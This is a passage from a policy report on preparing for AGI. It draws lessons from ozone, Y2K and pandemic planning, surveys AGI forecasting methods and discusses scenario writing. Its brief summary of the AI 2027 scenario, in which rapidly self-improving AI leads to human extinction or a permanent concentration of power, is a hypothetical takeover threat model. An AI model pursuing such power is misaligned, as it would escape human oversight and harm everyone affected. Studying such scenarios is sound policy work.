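IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from a Canadian research institute, names both the 1974 research and the discovery of the ozone hole as catalysts for the treaty. The order of events suggests that the hole hastened a process already under way. The Vienna Convention came first, and scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole when negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol. There was also little public pressure while the framework took shape. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that American, British, Chinese and Soviet newspapers carried very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985.

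DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, at first opposed regulation but later came to support the treaty. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, a campaign network, this was partly because the American aerosol ban had spurred work on alternatives, which DuPont hoped to export to Europe. The 1978 ban covered only some uses of CFCs, but it made the 1987 treaty cheaper, much as the small early payment in the previous section's example made later action more effective.

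IISD cites an estimate that the treaties prevented 63 million cases of cataract. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so each year of production between 1974 and 1987 added to damage that no later treaty could undo quickly.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, and assumed their programs would be replaced long before 2000. Many of the programs were still running in the 1990s. A computer that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate a pension or shut down machinery. The date was certain, but nobody knew how many systems would fail or how badly.

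In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Congress passed a law limiting the liability of companies that shared information about their systems in good faith. As the date approached, 175 to 200 people staffed a national information centre, and the federal disaster agency put about 800 employees on duty.

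The committee found no serious disruption anywhere, though some Medicare payments came late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system lost part of its capacity. It concluded that the spending had been necessary because doing nothing would have been too dangerous.

That conclusion deserves some scepticism, since the senators had spent two years urging people to prepare. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*, a 2009 retrospective, criticises their report for avoiding any deep inquiry into value for money. A House subcommittee did little better. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), it judged the federal spending justified partly because private companies had also spent heavily. Companies have reasons not to waste money, but they also feared lawsuits and were watching one another.

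The best evidence that the effort was larger than necessary comes from countries that did less. Analysts told the committee that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per head than the United States, yet those countries also got through the night without serious trouble. The senators admitted their surprise and suggested that outsiders had known little about how far these countries relied on computers, that latecomers had made quick repairs with methods the early starters had worked out, that multinational companies had fixed their own plants abroad, and that many operators had switched to manual control or kept extra staff on hand. These explanations are plausible and make the comparison imperfect, but the countries' experience still counts against the most alarming forecasts.

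In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower, but most of the money had already been spent. A large testing programme in 1996 might have saved far more than it cost, and repairs to banking and payroll software, where the fault was undoubtedly real, could still have gone ahead.

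### Pandemic planning before COVID-19

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion with federal agencies, twelve states, hospitals and private companies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new strain of influenza from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The planners modelled 110 million Americans falling ill and 586,000 dying.

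According to the department's draft report, dated October 2019, participants disagreed about whether the health department or the federal disaster agency should lead. States did not know how to ask for equipment, and officials gave inconsistent advice on closing schools. The department lacked the money and clear legal authority for a response on that scale, and American factories could not make enough masks, drugs or other supplies.

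Little was done in response to the exercise, though the White House later pointed to a September 2019 executive order on flu vaccines and a request for more pandemic funding. The report remained an unreleased draft until *The New York Times* published it in March 2020, when the states were already bidding against one another for masks. The exercise assumed the wrong virus but correctly identified institutional problems, including confusion over leadership. A plan to fix that confusion would have helped against either disease.

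Some of the failure was due to timing, since the two months between the draft report and the first cases in Wuhan were too short to build a mask industry. But officials had known about the supply problem for much longer. They had handed out tens of millions of high-grade masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Confidence may also have done some harm, since an international index rated the United States the best prepared country in the world the same month the report was drafted.

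No one was responsible for acting on the findings of Crimson Contagion, the 2019 pandemic exercise. The officials who ran it needed Congress to find the money, other departments to give up authority, and states to change their plans, but no rule required any of them to reply. At Asilomar, by contrast, the people who identified the danger could stop their own experiments immediately.

### Nanotechnology

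Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that small building almost anything, and warned that machines that could copy themselves might get out of control. By the time governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology, they also remembered the recent public revolt against genetically modified food.

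The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It also required agencies to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns during the research, and to involve the public through citizens' panels and similar events. The concerns it lists include the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", an idea that most members of Congress gave no thought to until some twenty years later.

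In 2005 the National Science Foundation used this mandate to fund the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, directed by David Guston. It was the first large programme to practise anticipatory governance under that name. Its researchers wrote scenarios with scientists and held a national citizens' forum on human enhancement in 2008. They also placed social scientists in laboratories to ask scientists about their choices while the scientists could still change a material or a procedure.

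Guston and his colleagues reported that some scientists changed their practices. It is much harder to tell whether the country governed nanotechnology better as a result, because the centre had no regulatory power, nobody can observe how the United States would have done without it, and the self-copying machines never appeared. The more serious worry turned out to be an ordinary one. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice. Toxicologists and workplace inspectors were better placed to deal with this than anyone who had prepared for Drexler's machines. The case supports funding people who can study whatever problems arise, but gives little support to detailed plans for the most dramatic forecast.

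### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Arizona centre could advise only those who chose to listen. The US Congress once had a similar advisory body of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972 so that members could vote on technical matters without depending on the president's experts or on lobbyists.

Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. Staff then assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, commissioned papers, and sent drafts to many reviewers. The panel did not have to agree, and the OTA took responsibility for the text. The finished report set out several policy options with their likely consequences and recommended none of them. This kept both parties willing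 to use the office, but it also meant no member could say the OTA had told Congress what to do. The OTA published about 750 reports in two decades.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said its studies were typically finished too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that other agencies already did similar work. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left, and remembered its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

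The complaint that the office was slow was fair, and slowness would be a bigger problem in AI policy, where a two-year study could describe systems that nobody uses any more. The complaint that it duplicated other agencies' work was weaker, because those agencies mostly audited existing programmes or summarised existing research. The office's main weakness was political, because it had few defenders outside Congress, and members had nothing to show voters when its advice led them to drop a bad idea. Parliaments in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands still have similar offices, and in 2019 the American government's audit agency expanded its technology assessment team.

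### Warnings ignored and false alarms

In its *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency finds many cases in which officials ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. Asbestos and lead in petrol are two of the best-known cases. Anyone who reads only these histories will think governments should nearly always act sooner. Critics of precaution replied that the agency had left out the false alarms, and the 2013 volume tries to answer them.

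In the agency's 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and checked whether each one was, according to The Nature Institute, an American research and education group. Irish Environment, an online magazine, reports that only four were. These were the swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of American maize. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had regulated. Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced" as a reason to avoid precaution.

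Four out of 88 is a damaging result for the people who compiled lists of false alarms, but it does not mean that only 5% of precautionary measures are unnecessary. To estimate that share, somebody would have to count the needless measures among all precautionary measures, including those that no critic listed. The review also counts only cases in which a government regulated and later learned that it need not have done. This excludes cases in which scientists, without government regulation, hold back valuable research over a danger that does not exist, as they did for some months in 1974.

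### The preparedness paradox

The swine flu vaccination campaign looked wasteful, and it was, because the virus had never spread beyond one army base. The year 2000 computer repairs also looked wasteful, but they may be why so little went wrong. This problem is known as the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed.

A little arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. Suppose there was a probability *p* that a danger was real, and that if it was real, preparation had a probability *e* of preventing all visible harm. After preparation and a quiet outcome, the probability that the danger was real is

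*p* × *e* / (*p* × *e* + 1 − *p*).

The more reliable the preparation, the less an observer learns about whether the danger was real when nothing happens. If the danger had a 50% chance of being real and the preparation was 90% reliable, a quiet outcome lowers that chance only to about 47%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If the preparation was only 20% reliable, the same outcome lowers it to 17%.

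Voters and finance ministers are unlikely to reason this way. According to the preface to the 2001 *Late lessons* volume, the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and short-term, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and come later. A minister can see what a stockpile of masks costs every year, and cutting the stockpile will do no visible harm until the next pandemic.

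The paradox is also convenient for anyone who has raised a false alarm. A consultant who sold useless repairs in 1999 could cite the uneventful new year as proof of his skill. Testing his claim requires a comparison with people who prepared less, or a direct measurement of the danger. The ozone case is convincing because scientists could measure chlorine in the atmosphere, and Italy and Russia provide a rough comparison for the year 2000 problem. Later experiments showed that recombinant DNA was safer than Berg had feared. Anyone starting a preparation programme should therefore decide in advance what to measure, while a comparison is still possible.

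### How far AGI resembles these cases

Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to prepare for advanced AI and found that both addressed a fairly novel and complicated risk, with little chance to learn safely from mistakes. But Asilomar dealt with experiments that people wanted to do immediately, whereas in 2015 most work on AI risk concerned events at least fifteen years away. She also noted that leading biologists had organised the response to recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. Both contrasts have since weakened. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, now chairs the international report on AI safety, and some of the risks it covers come from systems already in use.

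Precautions are easier to coordinate among few actors. A pause was possible in 1974 because recombinant DNA was a small field in which a few respected people could reach almost everybody, and a single agency could later enforce the guidelines through its grants. CFCs also had relatively few producers. Frontier AI looks similar because few companies can afford to train a leading system. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can alter and run it. The year 2000 problem involved far more actors than recombinant DNA or CFCs, but each had to repair only its own systems and gained directly from doing so. By contrast, a company that delays a risky AI system bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

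Commercial stakes make the 1974 pause a poor guide for AI. Inf'OGM (2025), a French outlet critical of genetic engineering, notes that private companies were seldom involved in genetic engineering research in 1975 and are now involved throughout the field. Berg and his colleagues risked delay and perhaps a rival publishing first, whereas AI developers have investors to repay and could lose their place in the market if they paused. DuPont, which acted after regulation had given it another product to sell, is a closer parallel.

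The largest difference between AGI and the ozone case is that AGI has no full substitute. Governments could ban CFC spray cans because other propellants worked nearly as well. People who want AGI want it for its generality, which no other product offers. Narrower systems may be substitutes for particular uses. For example, a hospital could buy a system that only reads scans, and a drug company could buy one that only designs proteins. A regulator who encouraged such systems would be copying part of the aerosol ban, but would not be offering developers a replacement for what they hope to build.

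The cases also moved at very different speeds. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the ozone hypothesis and was still useful, because the damage built up slowly. In a pandemic, governments have only weeks to act. AI capabilities change within months, while the effects on employment might still take decades, so one country could face fast and slow problems at once. AGI also has no fixed date like that of the year 2000 problem, which let thousands of organisations plan backwards from the same deadline.

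AGI also has no equivalent of the ozone measurements. The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected spray cans of harming it. The fall that Farman's team found was hard to explain away because it came from this long record, made with an established instrument, and other scientists could check it against satellite data. Tests of AI systems are much newer and far less reliable, so a company's rivals and other governments would have plenty of reasons to dispute an alarming result from its test.

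## Forecasting when AGI will arrive and what it will change

AI has nothing like the long ozone record, so officials who want to know how much time they have must rely on expert judgement and on trends in test results. Forecasters have offered many dates for AGI, but the dates often refer to different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms put it into widely used products. Only later does it measurably change productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. (Language models drafted this report, and staff at RAND, an American research organisation, directed and checked it.)

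### Expert surveys

The research group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers for their forecasts four times since 2016. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round, which drew 2,778 respondents and repeated nearly all the earlier questions. Some respondents name the year in which they think the probability of an event reaches a given level, such as 50%, and others give the probability for a given year. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves.

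The survey's main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before many of today's systems existed.

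The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. This is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks, and the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents picture a list of chores when asked about tasks, and a surgeon or a teacher when asked about occupations. Sarma and colleagues add that, even with the same definition, how a question is asked can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

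The sample is another weakness. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. The authors think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journal AI Impacts used for its list. Those people see new systems first, but they also have reasons to believe in their employers' products.

### Delphi panels

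In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read how the others reasoned, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the later rounds let people correct themselves. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), an Australian trade press article, describes a Delphi study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so a bad year of cybercrime might qualify without killing anyone.

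Organisers of a policy Delphi try to find out where experts disagree about policy, rather than pushing them towards a single answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on the future of European AI governance. They tested their questions at a meeting in Brussels in October 2023, and in April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round, which had 18 questions. Eight of these asked how likely and how desirable a statement about the future was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used themes from the comments to write a shorter second round about specific policies. Nineteen people answered it, twelve of whom had also answered the first, so 29 took part in all.

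To measure agreement, the researchers added up the shares of respondents who chose neighbouring points on the scale. They called a total above 80% high consensus, above 70% medium and above 60% low. When respondents rated how likely AI was to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, 45% chose 4 and 36% chose 5. The total of 81% counted as high consensus. Nearly everyone also thought this outcome undesirable.

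The most useful result is that about 86% of the experts thought strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 were desirable, but only 28% thought them likely. In the second round, 84% said that giving regulators enough resources for enforcement was important for keeping European rules up to date. Regulatory sandboxes, which the OECD recommends, ranked last of the six options. A government can learn from these answers which of its plans the experts expect to fail, but the answers do not help predict when AGI will arrive.

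With so few respondents, one person can change a result. If one of the 18 people behind the 81% had chosen 3 instead, the total would have fallen to 77% and the consensus from high to medium. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge may have made the panel more favourable to regulation. They also did not show the panel the full first-round results, and let new people join in the second round. These choices brought in more views but made it impossible to tell whether discussion would have changed anyone's mind.

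### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and check predictions, runs a panel that answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute can ask the same people a question again, so it can tell whether a change in the answers came from people changing their minds or from different people replying.

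Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

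The question asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say, so the Forecasting Research Institute can settle it without an agreed test for AGI. But a panelist might expect AGI in 2045 and also expect colleagues to deny it for years afterwards. Readers' comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it has already had to revise its account of an early result, because it had asked panelists to predict one another's answers and then presented the replies as ordinary probabilities.

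### Extrapolating measured trends

Other forecasters start from a measurement and assume that its trend will continue. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the best result at an 80% success rate was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If this length keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present length).

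A working month is about 160 hours, so the length of task the best system can complete would have to double 5.7 more times to reach it. If each doubling took four months, that would happen in the spring of 2028, and if each took seven months, in the autumn of 2029. For tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, the same assumptions give mid-2029 and late 2031. Using these dates to forecast AGI also requires deciding which length of task would amount to AGI, and whether software engineering is a fair guide to law or nursing.

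Other models project computing power. Their makers estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could transform the economy, then work out when a developer could afford it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes one such model from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends. With its default settings, the model gave a median arrival date of 2036 for such a system and a 70% chance of arrival by 2050. Epoch's staff did not present this as their overall view, since the settings only continue past trends.

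The trend itself may also mislead. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training data. A developer can also train a model to score highly on a well-known test, so the model's score may rise faster than its usefulness.

### The range of current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, collects forecasts from people who follow the field closely. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast among participants in the 2025 exercise was 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

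| Forecasters | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project participants, 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that most panelists accept as AGI | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
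| Forecasting panel experts, spring 2026 | AI that most panelists accept as AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Differences in definition explain only some of this spread. The AI Futures participants used a definition at least as demanding as the institute's panel did, yet they expect AI to meet it twenty years sooner. The groups also recruit participants differently. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend an evening forecasting it, which may make the AI Futures estimate earlier.

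### Forecasts of economic effects

The average expert on the institute's panel gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, and another 35% that it will matter more. But experts like these also forecast a fairly ordinary economy.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They first forecast how they expected the American economy to develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now,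 though laws and habits might still delay its use.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The table shows the median forecasts for the middle of the century. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62%.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation rate, 2050 | Rate if AI progress is rapid |
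|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For 2030, every group expected growth of 2.4% or 2.5% a year, close to the current rate. In the economists' rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends.

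A growth rate of 3.5% seems low for an economy in which machines outdo people at most kinds of work. Economists defended such figures by noting that electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, and by citing limits on energy and chips. Some theoretical models predict faster growth, including one cited in the paper in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

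The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their pooled forecasts for participation in 2050 ranged from below 45% to almost 65%. The researchers also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey. The final sample included just two economists from the group the researchers call well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed little, but it cannot correct for any difference of opinion between economists of similar background who agree to an eight-hour survey and those who refuse.

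### The track record

Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI, so the best available evidence of forecasters' accuracy comes from shorter-term forecasts about tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. Experts in the field gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

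This miss alone would not prove much, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but a more recent forecast also looks too low. In April 2026 the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks on METR's 80% measure, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 exercise did better. They were about right on test scores, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The last error is a concern for any plan that depends on voters noticing AI. Their success on test scores is a reason to take their date of 2030 seriously, but one good year of short-term forecasts is weak evidence about a much larger event.

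Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have mostly moved earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups it examined had shortened their estimates, and that none was especially reliable. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised in both directions about equally often, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that people have been too slow to learn from events. The people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build models all read the same news and often one another's work, so Sarma and colleagues overstate the independence of these methods when they argue that the shift is more convincing because it appears across all of them.

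Members of the public once gave much earlier dates for AGI than researchers did. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers a survey of 2,000 Americans. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. Combining the answers with the method AI Impacts used for its 2016 survey of researchers gives a 50% chance by 2026. The researchers' equivalent date was 2061, though their definition was somewhat stricter.

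As of late 2026, machines do not outperform most people at almost all such tasks, partly because many of these tasks are physical. That does not refute a forecast of 50%. Researchers have since moved their own date 19 years closer to the public's. But the Americans may not have known anything that researchers had missed, since people often answer "50%" when they have no idea.

The wording of the question may have mattered more. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, only 28.4% of whom said AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as people. The Americans had to give a probability for each date, whereas the Swedes could say that it would not happen. More of the Swedes, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Officials should not assume that the public has a settled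 view of the date.

### Comparing lead time with the early tail

Planners need an overall probability, which the institute's panel did not give directly. If there is an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all this century, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or roughly 40%.

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, so it is wrong to say the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2050.

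These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 30% and 80% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two estimates gives a 25%, 24% and 76% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 25%.

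Now suppose a government wants a treaty in force before AGI arrives, and the treaty will take thirteen years, as the Montreal Protocol did after the first warning about ozone. A planner who works back from the median year of 2050 would start in 2037. On the panel's figures there is about a 40% chance that AGI would arrive before the treaty. If the government starts now, the treaty is ready in 2039 and the chance of being late falls to about 20%. The general rule is

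latest start = year by which the chance of AGI reaches the level you can tolerate − lead time.

A government that will accept only a 10% chance of being late has to plan for AGI arriving unusually early. If the probability of arrival rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to the panel's figure for 2039, it reaches 10% in about 2032. By that standard, work on the treaty should have begun around 2019, while a three-year retraining scheme could wait until about 2029. The median year is the same for both, so a planner couldn't use it to decide which to start first.

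AGI could arrive long before the median forecast date. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. For harms that do not depend on AGI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, preparation timed to even the earlier date would come too late.

The tails of a forecast are also its least reliable part, since few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% one. Expensive measures based on them therefore need care. A small chance of AGI arriving early can justify drafting a treaty or training negotiators, but it may not justify rebuilding the welfare system.

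### When forecasters disagree by decades

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may not refer to the same event. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026 in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Someone who holds that view and someone who expects AGI in 2050 may agree about everything today's systems can do but define AGI differently.

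Choosing the most impressive expert will not remove any real disagreement that remains. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the institute's forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Averaging the dates is a mistake too. The midpoint between the AI Futures participants' 2030 and the panel's 2050 is 2040, a date that neither group favours and that hides the chance of a very early arrival. It is better to average the probabilities. The panel's figures imply roughly a 6% chance by 2030, and the AI Futures participants gave 50%. A planner who thinks there is one chance in four that the faster group is right gets

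0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 50% = 17%.

This is only a rough guide because the definitions differ, but it shows that a planner who mostly trusts the group that forecasts a later arrival still has to take the possibility of AGI by 2030 seriously.

Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each measure to the stage that matters for it, so that security measures follow what AI systems can do and help for workers follows changes in employment. They also recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how far a particular treaty or investment would change the chance of some event. A minister could use that estimate, but would learn little from being told only that the event has a 20% chance of happening.

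Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would only partly settle how it will affect employment. If experts disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy, as the Chicago study found, they would still disagree even if they all knew the arrival date. A labour ministry may learn more by spending its research money on faster hiring and wage statistics than on another survey about AGI.

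## Writing scenarios and running crisis exercises

People write scenarios and run crisis exercises to work out in advance which decisions a minister would face the week AGI arrives, whose agreement she would need, and what information she would lack. She would not know these things even if she knew exactly when AGI would arrive. Unlike a forecast, which gives the probability of an event, a scenario describes a series of events in enough detail for readers to see how one leads to the next and where somebody could have intervened.

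Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks it useful to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. "Disruption caused by AI" is too vague for a health ministry to rehearse, so an exercise needs a specific event, such as forty hospitals losing their patient records one morning.

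### Writing a scenario

Some writers start with many possible futures and narrow them down. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, produced five scenarios this way for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They consulted experts, identified the factors that could vary, and applied morphological analysis, in which analysts list the values each factor could take and discard combinations whose values contradict each other. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations, many of them contradictory. For example, governments could not run all AI development as a secret military project while every company published its models. The writers then pick a few of the remaining combinations and turn each into a story. On the project's website, the Centre names two main variables behind its scenarios, one of which is whether AI that automates research makes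 capabilities grow rapidly.

An official with several scenarios can check whether a proposed measure would help in all of them. A team that writes only one can work out in much more detail how events affect each other, as the AI Futures Project did.

### *AI 2027* and its record

The project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, praises the earlier one as almost entirely right but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the US to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to win at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

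The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting each where the last ended, then threw the draft away and began again. They also used trend data, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research while racing against Chinese and American rivals. During 2027 its systems progress from automating all coding to superintelligence, and the story ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. At the launch, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare.

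In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. A detailed story can evidently get a politician's attention, though nobody has shown that this one changed a policy.

Because the scenario contained numbers and dates, the team could later grade its own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. For example, the leading company's value reached $500 billion two months after publication in the scenario but about six months after publication in reality, so progress on that measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

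| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. If the team had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress. They had also published a faulty graph forecasting the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model the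 graph was supposed to show.

Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also did badly, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, as one of them explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. The speed-up is hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 slowed software developers down, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed.

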